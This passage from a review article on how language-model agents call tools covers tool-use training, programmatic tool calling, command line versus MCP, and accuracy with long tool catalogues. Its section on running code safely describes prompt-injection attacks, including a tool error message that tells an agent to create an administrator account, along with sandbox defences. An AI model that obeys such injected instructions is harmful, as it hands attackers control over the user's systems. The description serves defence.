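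But this advantage disappeared in other code that needed the same function, where editing matched 10% to 21% of lines and replacing the name matched 14% to 23%. The edits seem to have taught the models a particular line of code more than how to use the new function in general. Both methods also require someone to notice that an API has changed and supply the replacement.

### Training a general skill

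Yu and colleagues criticise earlier trained models for still depending on documentation in the prompt. For a changing catalogue, that dependence is an advantage, because a developer can update the documentation without changing the model. OpenAI's 2023 function-calling models already used tools from descriptions in the prompt, and much recent training aims to improve this general skill.

Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, built one of the largest sets of environments for training models to use tools. They had AI agents create 8,172 working MCP servers, with 64,755 tools in total, from public documentation. Each server has its own data, which tool calls can read or change. They combined small, checkable tasks on these servers into 11,884 longer ones, with a median of 20 steps. After each step, software checks the data and the tools' results to see whether the step succeeded, without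 requiring a particular sequence of calls.

Training began with examples from Kimi K3, a stronger model. If Kimi failed at a step, the system restored the data to its state before that step and let it try again, so one mistake did not waste the whole task. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks itself and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. At each step, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point. An attempt has a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training uses

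*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts succeeds, its *A* is positive and three times as large as the negative *A* of each failure. If all four succeed or all four fail, *A* is zero, and the step does not favour any of them.

They scored the models on BFCL V4, a broad test of tool calling, on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and on Claw-Eval, a set of agent tasks.

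| Model | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, as released | 41.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| WEFT-14B, after training on examples | 59.7% | 64.0% | 35.2% |
| WEFT-14B, after reinforcement learning as well | 62.2% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as released | 67.3% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| WEFT-35B-A3B | 63.4% | 74.3% | 64.0% |

Rewarding each step separately seems to matter. When Mao and colleagues gave a single reward for the whole task instead, reinforcement learning lowered the τ²-Bench scores of the two smaller models (8B and 14B).

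The 14B model scored much higher than the released Qwen3-14B overall but lower on BFCL's single-call categories. In one of these, it scored 66.7%, compared with 82.4% for the released model. The 35B model scored lower on all three benchmarks than the released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which started from the same base. The smaller models' gains were large partly because the older Qwen3 models had received little training on long tasks.

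Training can also make a small model better at choosing tools from a list. *UniToolCall* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that chose the right tools about 93% of the time in single-step tests that included distractors, which are tools the task does not need. According to the paper, this was better than the much larger Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On multi-step tasks, the model scored 80.7%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

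### Whether the skill carries over to new tools

The main objection to training is that a model's weights go out of date. Patil and colleagues noted in 2023 that API documentation often changes faster than developers can retrain their models. The usual reply is that a model trained to read documentation can still use that skill after the calls it memorised go out of date. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agents, likewise attributes success with unfamiliar tools to understanding their documentation rather than remembering patterns of calls.

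Training on tool calls does not automatically teach this skill. *WeaveAgent* (2026) trained three models to choose between two tools for analysing satellite images, then tested them on 62 requests that needed a third tool, whose definition was in the catalogue the models received. None of the models ever chose it. One chose the familiar detection tool 48 times, the familiar segmentation tool 3 times and no tool 11 times. With only two tools in training, a model can learn to choose between them without reading their definitions.

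Models with broader training can have a milder form of the same bias. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained only on records of correct tool use preferred tools that resembled those in its training data. Training the model to try out tools before using them for the task helped most when a request needed unfamiliar ones.

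*Toolcompass* (2026) offers a possible explanation. After standard reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations group tool calls mainly by application rather than by what the calls do. Searching a mailbox and searching a shop's orders are similar operations, but the model represents them quite differently, so practice with one helps little with the other.

Some training methods target this weakness. *GenTool* (2025) gives a model the same request twice, first without a suitable tool and then with one added, so that it learns to check what is available. It also pairs strong tools with weak ones, and the model has to notice the difference. For example, if a user asks for New York's best restaurants and their cuisines, the weak tool returns only the restaurants. *AdaReasoner* (2026) trains models to use image tools and tests them with completely new definitions for tools that do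 the same jobs as before.

WEFT's results suggest that practice with many tools helps, since its benchmarks provide their own tools. WEFT trained on 64,755 tools and WeaveAgent on two, which probably explains much of the difference in their results, although the tasks and models also differed. But even a model that reads documentation well needs the current definition, so a developer with a large catalogue still needs a way to choose which definitions to show. If a tool changes but its definition does not, the model cannot learn about the change by reading the definition.

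## Writing code and using a few general tools

Tool search shortens the tool definitions in a prompt, but not the results the tools return. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads every result in full, even if it needs only a total or a single name. Programmatic tool calling avoids this by having the model write a short program that calls the tools, processes their results outside the prompt and returns only the answer.

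Some developers go further and argue that a model that can write programs needs few special tools. They would replace most of the catalogue with a command line, somewhere to run code, and documentation the model can read.

### One program instead of dozens of calls

Anthropic illustrates programmatic calling with a manager who asks which members of a team went over their travel budget in the third quarter. The model has one tool that lists a department's members, one that returns a person's expenses, and one that gives the spending limit for each level of seniority. The team's 20 members have more than 2,000 lines of expenses. With ordinary calls, all of those lines enter the prompt, and the model has to add up each person's spending and compare it with the right limit.

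With programmatic calling, the model writes something like this instead:

```python
people = await get_team_members("engineering")

limits = {}
for person in people:
    level = person["level"]
    if level not in limits:
        limits[level] = (await get_budget_by_level(level))["travel_limit"]

for person in people:
    lines = await get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
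    if spent > limits[person["level"]]:
        print(person["name"], spent, limits[person["level"]])
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to other systems. Each time it calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool. The result goes to the program instead of the prompt. The model receives only what the program prints, in this case two or three names with their totals.

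Anthropic also estimates that a program with 20 or more calls avoids at least 19 passes through the model. That overstates the saving for models that can request several calls in one reply. Such a model could list the team on its first pass, request all the expenses and limits on its second, and answer on its third.

In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, programmatic calling cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on internal knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on the GIA benchmark. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks it ran, so some of the accuracy gains could be due to chance.

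Anthropic advises against using programs for single lookups with small results or for tasks where the model should consider the intermediate results itself. In the travel example, the program adds up every amount that `get_expenses` returns, so it could name the wrong person if someone filed a laptop under travel or the tool recorded a refund as a positive number. A model that read the expense lines might notice the error, but it might also make a mistake adding up 100 numbers.

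### Catalogues as files and code libraries

To write a program, the model has to know which functions exist and what they return. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* suggests presenting the catalogue as files, with a folder for each MCP server and a file for each tool. The model lists the folders, then reads the definitions in the files that look relevant.

Suppose a user wants to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again as an argument to the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens. With files, the model reads the two tools' definitions and writes a few lines of code that pass the transcript directly from one service to the other.

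Anthropic estimates that loading definitions this way would cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. It reports no test behind these figures and no success rates, so they illustrate the possible reduction but are not evidence that agents find the right files.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had already tried a similar approach. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes software that turns the tool definitions from an MCP server into a library of TypeScript code. The model then needs only one tool, which runs the TypeScript it writes. Varda and Pai argue that this works better because models have learned from millions of real software projects but from relatively few tool calls, most of them artificial. Their first version kept tool results out of the prompt but still included the whole library, with every tool's definition.

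A later version removed the definitions as well. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server for Cloudflare's own API, which has more than 2,500 operations. Listing each one as a tool would take 1.17 million tokens, or about 470 per operation. The server instead offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose definitions take about 1,000 tokens. Both accept JavaScript code.

In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic. The agent consults Cloudflare's documentation and learns that it needs the firewall and the attack-protection rules. It then runs a program that searches the API description and prints the ten operations whose addresses contain `firewall/waf` or `rulesets`. A second search finds the exact name of the attack-protection setting, and the agent then uses `execute` to look up the site's current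 rules. The whole process takes four tool calls.

The 1,000-token figure doesn't include search output. The agent still has to find the right operation, and its search matches only Cloudflare's own terms, which it learned from the documentation in this example. Carey also notes that the fixed token count applies to one API, and that each further MCP server adds its own definitions to the prompt.

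Letting a model browse files to find functions may work poorly when there are many of them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC, 2026) tested models that looked for functions in a file system. Their accuracy fell by 32 percentage points when the researchers added unrelated functions to bring the total to 128. Accuracy held steady for models that wrote programs with all 128 functions described in the prompt. The test had only 31 requests and used one way of arranging the files, and a better layout might improve the results.

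### Programs compared with direct calls

In their main experiment, Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 requests from BFCL V4, most of which need only a few calls. Each model answered once with ordinary structured calls and once with a Python script. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, but most of the gains were within the margin of error. The clear exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from 73.5% to 84.1%.

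GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost between 20 and 27 points. They often wrote line breaks as visible characters instead of starting a new line, so any longer script crashed. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the models belonging to older generations, but GPT-5.4 mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which did not have the problem. Correcting the line breaks automatically before running each script might recover much of the loss.

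Scripts also helped some models with long chains of calls. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% on chains of 2 to 20 calls, but seven of the 14 models did worse with scripts. The functions in this test only returned the arguments they received, so the models had to work out every intermediate value themselves. A model can calculate the area of a square this way, but it would have to look up a colleague's hotel bill, so the result does not carry over to chains that depend on real data.

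Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks using ten working MCP servers. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. One agent called the tools directly, while the other wrote a program and rewrote it if it failed.

The agent that wrote programs used fewer tokens, finished sooner on average and usually needed only one or two programs, while the other agent took dozens of turns. The difference in token use grew with the number of servers. Three copies of GPT-4o graded the work and gave the two agents similar scores on most tasks.

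On some of the three-server tasks, however, programs scored lower than direct calls because they lacked a branch for a situation the model had not foreseen. An agent that calls tools one at a time can adjust when it sees an unexpected result. Direct calls also sometimes did better on tasks that involved reading and summarising Wikipedia or Reddit, where the model has to judge the text itself. Felendler and colleagues had only four three-server tasks, so they could show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

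### Programs that keep their state

A model has to finish writing an ordinary program before it has seen any data. If the program assumes that an expense report has a field called `amount` and the field is called `total`, it crashes, and the next program may have to fetch everything again. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with interactive programmatic tool calling, which works like a computational notebook. The model runs code in small pieces, and each piece can use the variables that earlier ones created. It can fetch the expense reports, print one to check its format and then write the calculation.

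The prompt starts with only the names of the available APIs. The model types an API's name followed by two question marks to see its functions, and can inspect a single function's schema the same way. The system also adds notes to the documentation after errors, which may help when tools change.

The researchers built a benchmark of 240 tasks on ten simulated services, including calendars, grocery delivery and payments. In a typical task, the agent must buy everything on a shopping list while spending as little cash as possible. It has gift cards for several shops, but not every shop stocks every item. The 100 main tasks need an average of 88 API calls each. Another 70 include a follow-up question, and the other 70 include a simulated service failure. Software checks the final answer and, where relevant, the resulting data, but not the steps the agent took.

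They tested ten models three times each. For six of them, the table shows the share of tasks completed and the tokens used per task, not accounting for caching.

| Model | Direct calls | Separate programs | I-PTC | Tokens per task, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% | 78,000 / 60,000 / 48,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1% | 59.1% | 68.0% | 123,000 / 72,000 / 45,000 |
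| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 167,000 / 95,000 / 65,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 145,000 / 88,000 / 67,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 172,000 / 184,000 / 85,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 139,000 / 218,000 / 112,000 |

Programs raised completion rates by 15 to 53 percentage points, far more than in Anthropic's tests. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, which the researchers designed around work that suits programs well: dozens of dependent calls, filtering and arithmetic. The Claude models completed slightly fewer tasks with I-PTC than with separate programs, and used more tokens with separate programs than with direct calls.

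Most of I-PTC's advantage over separate programs seems to come from looking up definitions when needed, which is the idea behind tool search. GPT-5.4 mini completed 59.1% of tasks with separate programs, 65.8% when it could also look up definitions, and 68.1% when its variables persisted as well. Looking up definitions cut its token use from 72,000 to 40,000 per task.

Persistent variables helped most with follow-up questions. In one task, the user asks for a time when four people can meet, then says that one of them can't come. The three models that Mao and colleagues examined averaged 27 to 31 API calls on such follow-ups with separate programs, but only 4 to 8 with I-PTC, because the calendars were still in memory.

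Very small models did not benefit from writing programs. In the Qwen3.5 family, the versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did slightly worse writing programs than calling tools directly, and the benefit began at 4 billion.

### The command line against MCP

A command line lets an agent use software that already exists. To propose a change to a project on GitHub, the agent can run `gh pr create`, using GitHub's command-line program. It can usually get instructions for an unfamiliar program by running it with `--help`. The prompt needs to define only the tool that runs commands, however many programs are installed.

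In July 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher argued that MCP takes up too much context and makes tools hard to combine, because the model has to carry results from one call to the next. He suggested trying the same GitHub task with and without MCP. In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reported that agents with only a terminal and a file system matched or beat agents with MCP tools on several business platforms. The tasks were simple, each needing a handful of API calls on one platform.

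Published estimates of how many tokens agents use with MCP range from about 3 to 35 times as many as without it. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the question in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* by testing five models and seven agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, on one GitHub task. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. It used either GitHub's official MCP server, which had 44 tools, or a command line with `gh` installed. After each run, they inspected the repository to see what the agent had done.

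In 13 cases, the same model in the same agent program completed the task with both MCP and the command line. MCP used 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive. Both methods failed in 3 of 19 runs.

The choice of agent program made a larger difference. With no MCP server connected, the median successful run used 14,660 tokens in pi, a minimal agent program, and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the second figure is based on two runs. Much of this gap probably comes from the instructions and built-in tools that an agent program sends with every request. Claude Code sends 27 built-in tool definitions, and its first request is about 22,000 tokens.

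The task also suited the command line because GitHub's program is public and widely documented. A model would start with much less information about a command that one company wrote for its own staff, so it would have to read more instructions before using it.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026) removed that familiarity from the comparison in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. They presented the actions available in three simulated environments (household chores, online shopping and science experiments) either as MCP tools or as text commands created for the test, and used the same software to carry out the actions in both cases. Across six models, commands scored higher in 10 of the 18 comparisons and MCP in 8. Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of the household tasks with commands and only 20.1% with MCP, but on shopping it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. The two scores for DeepSeek-v4-Flash,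 the strongest model overall, differed by less than four points in every environment. Neither format was better in general, but the choice sometimes made a large difference for the weaker models.

### What agents use when they have both

Neon, a database company, offers both an MCP server and a command-line program. According to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, calls to the server grew 79-fold between December 2025 and October 2026, while use of the command-line program grew 21-fold. The server had about twice as many daily users, even though Neon's own instructions for agents recommend the command line. Andre Landgraf of Neon suggests this is because an agent sees the tools of every connected server but has to remember that a command exists.

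This is one company's observation about its own products, and usage does not show which method works better. ChatGPT and Claude Desktop made 46% of the server's calls in October, and many users of these chat applications may have no command line where the agent could run Neon's program.

CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software, had an experience that fits Landgraf's explanation. *When MCP is present, it always wins* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a button that gave customers a ready-made prompt telling their agent to run a particular command. More customers clicked the button than ran the command. Sandoval found in tests that agents ignored the instruction when CircleCI's MCP server was also connected. Similarly, Alier Forment and colleagues had to withhold the `gh` program's login details in their MCP runs so that agents could not switch to it unnoticed.

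### Running the code safely

A program written by a model can do anything its environment allows, including things nobody asked for. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 kinds of attack on agents that write code, and tried four of them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one, a database tool returned an error message containing an instruction to create an administrator account with full access. These agents use error messages to correct their code, so the instruction became input for the next program. In another, a misleading tool description caused the agent to write failing programs in an endless loop.

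An agent that makes direct calls also reads hostile text in tool results, but it makes one call at a time, so a person or software can check each one. A single program may make dozens of calls before anyone sees a result.

Varda and Pai limit the damage a program can do by running each one in a new sandbox without internet access. The program can reach only the connected MCP servers, and software outside the sandbox holds the access keys, so the program can't leak them. It can still do harm through a permitted tool. For example, if the agent has a tool that deletes customer records, a faulty loop can delete all of them.

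Keeping data in the sandbox can also protect privacy. In one scheme Anthropic describes, a program copies customers' details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce. If the program prints a row, the model sees placeholders instead of the names and email addresses, and the software restores the real values when it passes them to the next tool. Anthropic acknowledges that running such code requires a secure environment, limits on computing resources and monitoring, none of which direct tool calls need.

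A full command line with internet access is harder to contain, because the agent can run any installed program and contact any server. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, cited this risk as a reason he returned to MCP in July. He argued that MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and that small models running on a laptop can use them reasonably well.

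## Does a longer tool list still mislead the strongest models?

Retrievers and tool search shorten the prompt, which saves tokens with any model. They improve results only if a long list makes the model choose badly. Weaker models choose badly from long lists, but the evidence on the strongest models conflicts, partly because most tests change several things at once.

A longer list gives the model more tools to compare, takes up more tokens, and is more likely to contain tools that resemble the right one. The extra tokens matter because many models handle long prompts less reliably than short ones. If a shop assistant's developer adds 100 tools for chess and astronomy, the list has more tools and more tokens, but none of the new tools looks like a way to track a parcel. Adding a single `get_order_history` beside `get_order_details` hardly changes the length but could do more harm. Shorter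 definitions reduce tokens, clearer ones reduce confusion between similar tools, and only a shortlist reduces the number of tools.

### Models from 2024 and early 2025

For *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) took 858 requests from the tool-calling test BFCL and put each correct function in a list of randomly chosen others. The lists ranged from about 8,000 tokens (49 functions) to 120,000 tokens (741 functions), and the correct function's position varied from near the beginning to near the end.

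Accuracy fell sharply for most open models. On the simplest requests, Llama 3.1 70B chose and filled in the right function 93% of the time in its best condition and 22% in its worst. Mistral Large fell from 94% to zero because it began to invent function names. GPT-4o fell only from 94% to 76%. On one of the three sets of requests, it did better with longer lists when the correct function stayed near the beginning.

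In this test, each added function lengthened the prompt by about 160 tokens, so the effects of tool count and prompt length are hard to separate. A second experiment by the same researchers helps, because it lengthened the prompt without adding tools. They asked the models questions about a single tool result and increased its length from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74% to 35% and GPT-4o from 69% to 64%. Long prompts alone were enough to confuse the open models, which probably explains much of their sharp drop on long tool lists.

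Around the same time, Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, found that using retrieval instead of listing every MCP tool raised accuracy from 14% to 43%. In their stress test with 1 to 11,100 tools, accuracy clearly declined as the collection grew. People often misquote the first result. For example, Pilarinos (2026), in *MCP Tool Overload*, a post on a software company's blog, describes accuracy falling from 43% to under 14% as the number of tools grew, but the higher figure is for retrieval and the lower one is for listing every tool.

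Small commercial models declined more gently. Laddha and colleagues gave three of them 500 requests, each with one correct tool among 10, 50 or 100:

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a context window of a million tokens, scored 87.4% with 500 tools, almost the same as with 100, but only 65% with 2,000. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts only one tool as correct for each request. A pool of 2,000 tools from about 300 servers probably contains others that would do the job.

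*MCP-Universe* (2025) measured success on whole tasks instead of single tool choices. When the researchers connected unrelated servers, for a total of 94 tools, Claude Sonnet 4's success on map and navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11%, and GPT-4.1's on browser tasks fell from 23% to 15%. The percentages are consistent with 45 map and navigation tasks and 39 browser tasks, so the losses would be five tasks and three.

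### Vague requests in a real office catalogue

The most thorough test of newer models comes from Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4,105 requests written by GPT-4o, with lists of 51 to 584 tools. The tools came from Superhuman's office assistant, whose full catalogue has 584 tools in 110 groups such as Gmail, Jira and Google Translate.

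When a request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", the models scored above 90% at every list length.

Other requests described only the need, such as emailing the team about a deadline. Several tools could fit, so the researchers measured precision, the share of the model's picks that fit the request, and recall, the share of fitting tools that the model picked. They combined the two in the usual way:

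F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The last column of the table gives results when an embedding search first cut the 584 tools to the 20 closest matches.

| Model | Measure | 51 tools | 230 tools | 584 tools | Best 20 of 584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 68.1% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | F1 | 58.2% | 51.3% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Precision | 76.5% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
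| GPT-5.1 | F1 | 63.7% | 55.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Precision | 79.1% | 76.0% | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | F1 | 66.3% | 64.4% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

Gillespie and Perry emphasise the drop in F1 of 16 to 23 points, but this overstates how far the models were misled. As the catalogue grew, the average number of fitting tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. F1 is lower when a model doesn't pick all of them, even though a user who wants an email sent needs only one email tool. If a model always picks exactly one fitting tool, its precision is 100%, its recall is 1/*v* for *v* fitting tools, and its F1 is 2/(1 + *v*). With the two averages, its F1 is 77% for the short list and 48% for the long one, a drop of 29 points even though the model made no mistakes.

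Precision is a better guide here, and it fell too, by 8 points for GPT-5.4, 14 for GPT-5.1 and 10.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the shortlist of 20, precision returned to roughly its level with the 51-tool list or higher. Some of that recovery came from the order of the tools, because the search puts the best matches first and the models favour tools near the top. Shuffling the shortlists reduced their average F1 advantage from 8.8 to 6.8 points. Most of the advantage remained, so long lists did lead these three models to make worse choices when the request was vague.

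By contrast, lengthening every definition with examples and tags changed F1 for individual tools by less than a point. The extra information could have offset some harm from the extra tokens, but the result doesn't suggest that tokens were the main problem at this scale.

The pattern held for 1,435 real user requests from the assistant's traffic, which three linguists labelled. None of the requests named a tool. With all 584 tools, the three models had F1 scores of 28% to 36%, and the shortlist raised all three to between 44% and 46%.

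GPT-5.4's F1 was lower with a shortlist of 20 tools chosen by BM25 (32.8%) than with all 584 tools (42.1%). BM25's shortlist was bad because the office tools share so much vocabulary that word matching cannot tell them apart.

### General tools that crowd out specific ones

When GPT-5.4 had all 584 tools, its most common mistake was to pick a general-purpose tool, such as a general assistant, when a specific tool existed for the request. It did this in 19% of its picks with the full list and 4% with the shortlist. It confused two similar tools of the same kind in only about 3% of picks, with or without the shortlist.

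Kher and colleagues at Microsoft found the same weakness when they compared giving a model every tool with giving it only the tools picked by TRACER, their retriever that learns from past runs. On customer-service conversations for a shop and a phone company, GPT-5.4 chose the correct next tool 57.2% of the time when given all 128 tools and 61.9% when given TRACER's five. GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Large 3 also did better with five. Grok 4.20 did 0.3 points worse, well within normal variation.

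Many of GPT-5.4's errors involved `get_order_details`, a broad tool that partly covers many requests. The researchers looked at 315 steps where the correct choice was one of five narrower tools, such as one that splits an order into two shipments. GPT-5.4 chose `get_order_details` instead on 36.4% of those steps with the full list and 16.4% with TRACER.

These gains are weak evidence that length itself causes errors, because TRACER's picks reflect information from past runs that the full list lacks. Its advantage also tended to be larger on smaller catalogues of 46 and 91 tools, whereas it should have grown with the catalogue if length were the main cause. A short list chosen without that information can be much worse than the full one. With 46 tools, Grok 4.20 chose correctly 62.4% of the time from the full list but only 35.8% of the time from ten tools picked by an ordinary search of their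 descriptions.

On a banking benchmark with 103 tools, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored higher with the full list than with TRACER's shortlists. TRACER handles general-purpose tools badly, but even after Kher and colleagues added three of them to every shortlist, the two models scored 3.4 and 2.1 points lower, respectively, than with the full list.

Better choices at single steps did not always lead to more completed tasks. When agents worked through the shop and phone conversations on their own, GPT-5.4 completed 58.3% of tasks with TRACER at its best setting and 58.2% with all 128 tools. At 8 of the 12 combinations of catalogue and shortlist size, GPT-5.4 did worse with TRACER than with the full list. GPT-5.4 mini gained up to 15 points with TRACER on the largest catalogue. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.4, tool search also saved tokens but left accuracy unchanged. A strong model can often recover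 from a poor choice by reading the result and trying another tool, whereas a weaker one is more likely to get stuck.

A test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, suggests the opposite. *TaReD* (2026) reports that an agent with short descriptions of all 457 tools completed 52.0% of tasks, while one that started with a selection of tools and could add missing ones from the documentation completed 58.7%. The percentages fit 150 tasks, so the difference is about ten tasks. An agent with the same selection but no way to add tools did slightly worse than the one with the full list, as one would expect if a long list distracts the agent a little and a missing tool hurts it more.

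### How much similarity matters

Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, a study from Oracle, doubled a catalogue and recorded how often three models chose the right tool:

| Model | 536 tools | 1,036 tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.8% | 61.1% |

GPT-5's loss of 5.4 points is often cited as proof that long lists still mislead strong models, but the test had only 121 requests, so the loss amounts to six or seven of them. For two independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about

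√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 121) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 points, which is more than the loss. Using the same requests for both lists makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to settle the matter. The share of requests in which GPT-5 got everything right, including the arguments, hardly moved, from 62.7% to 62.4%.

Accuracy depended far more on the choice of catalogue than on its size. GPT-5 chose correctly 84.5% of the time on a different collection of 1,138 tools, where most requests needed three tools at once, and 94% of the time on a set of 124 business tools. The catalogue where it did worse contains pairs such as `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list`, whose original descriptions do not explain when to use each one.

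Ghoshal and colleagues then had software revise the general instructions and the tool descriptions, based on the models' mistakes. On the smaller list, the software added distinguishing hints to only 55 descriptions. With these revisions, GPT-5's accuracy with 1,036 tools rose to 78.7%, higher than its original score with half as many. A shortlist of 20 tools did not remove the drop in accuracy on the longer list, which also suggests that the drop came from difficulty telling certain tools apart.

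Similar tools can mislead a strong model even on a very short list. Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists of five functions ranked by a search. When the search ranked the right function below first place, usually because another function matched the request's words better, the model chose the right one only 60.9% of the time.

More recently, *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, running in Codex, could find the tools for each task in a catalogue that changes from version to version. The model found 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it selected were relevant. Researchers then gave it only the tools that the task had used in any version, some of them withdrawn or overlapping. It did much better when they removed those and left only the right ones. A list drawn from one task is unlikely to be long, so its length probably explains little of that gap.

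Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, varied similarity directly. They turned the steps of solved mathematics problems into about 12,000 tools and added distractors at five levels of similarity. Distractors barely affected the strongest models' scores, but this is almost no evidence of how well those models choose tools, because they answered most questions without calling one. GPT-5 scored 99.2% both with only the necessary tools and with five moderately similar distractors added, but it called a tool on only about 4% to 5% of questions, since it could do the mathematics unaided. Gemini 3.1 Pro called one on 5% to 19%.

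The results for Claude 4.6 are more informative because it used tools on about two-thirds of the questions. On those questions, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.5% when the five distractors were added. But five distractors is a small number, and Claude too could solve most problems without help, scoring 97.8% even when every necessary tool was missing.

Distractor similarity affected the three weaker models differently in tests with up to 50 distractors. As the distractors became more similar, Qwen2.5-7B's stability score, which measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps, fell from 94% to 87%. GPT-4o mini's score stayed near 90%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 66% to 73%.

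How many similar tools a real catalogue contains depends on how someone assembled it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that only 2.8% of tool descriptions in 400 randomly chosen MCP servers were near-duplicates, all within a single server. In the raw BFCL data, 68.8% of entries exactly repeat another entry's name and description, so researchers who pool the data without removing repeats may list the right tool several times and count most of the copies as wrong. A company's own catalogue may also contain more overlap than a random draw, since someone who connects Gmail may well connect Outlook too. Gillespie and Perry measured this kind of overlap.

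### The rule of 30 to 50 tools

Developers often hear that a model gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50 of them. The clearest source is Anthropic's documentation for tool search, which states that Claude's accuracy "degrades significantly" beyond that range. The documentation doesn't identify the test, model or task behind the figure. Anthropic's internal tests of tool search can't confirm the figure either, because the company has not published how many tools they used.

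Product limits make the number look better established than it is. A user's post on the code editor Cursor's forum, *Proposal for an MCP-RAG System in Cursor IDE*, mentions that Cursor supported up to 40 tools. Pilarinos lists this cap alongside maximums of 128 for OpenAI's service and about 120 for Claude, and argues that the companies have converged. But the largest cap is about three times the smallest, and a company can cap the list to save money, time or room in the context window.

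None of the tests described here shows a sudden drop between 30 and 50 tools. The small models that Laddha and colleagues tested still chose correctly 92% to 94% of the time with 50 tools, and their accuracy declined steadily from there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision in the office catalogue was 79.1% with 51 tools, 79.8% with 120 and 76.0% with 230, and fell noticeably only beyond that. Most of the models that flew drones with 98 tools completed at least 90% of their routine missions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, made mistakes with just five tools. The rule gives developers a reasonable point to start measuring, but it does not mark a limit of the models.

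### A test that would settle the question

The comparisons above tested models much weaker than the strongest current ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest study of list length, *Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026), is small. It gave a Qwen agent 42 and then 200 tools, and the agent completed 9 of 10 tasks both times, while token use nearly doubled. A list of 2,000 tools did not fit in the context window. Ten tasks could reveal a collapse in the success rate but not a drop of five or ten percentage points. Li and colleagues found that models more often call no tool at all as the list grows, but this has not yet been tested again on newer models.

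A decisive experiment would use the same tasks and current models throughout and vary one thing at a time:

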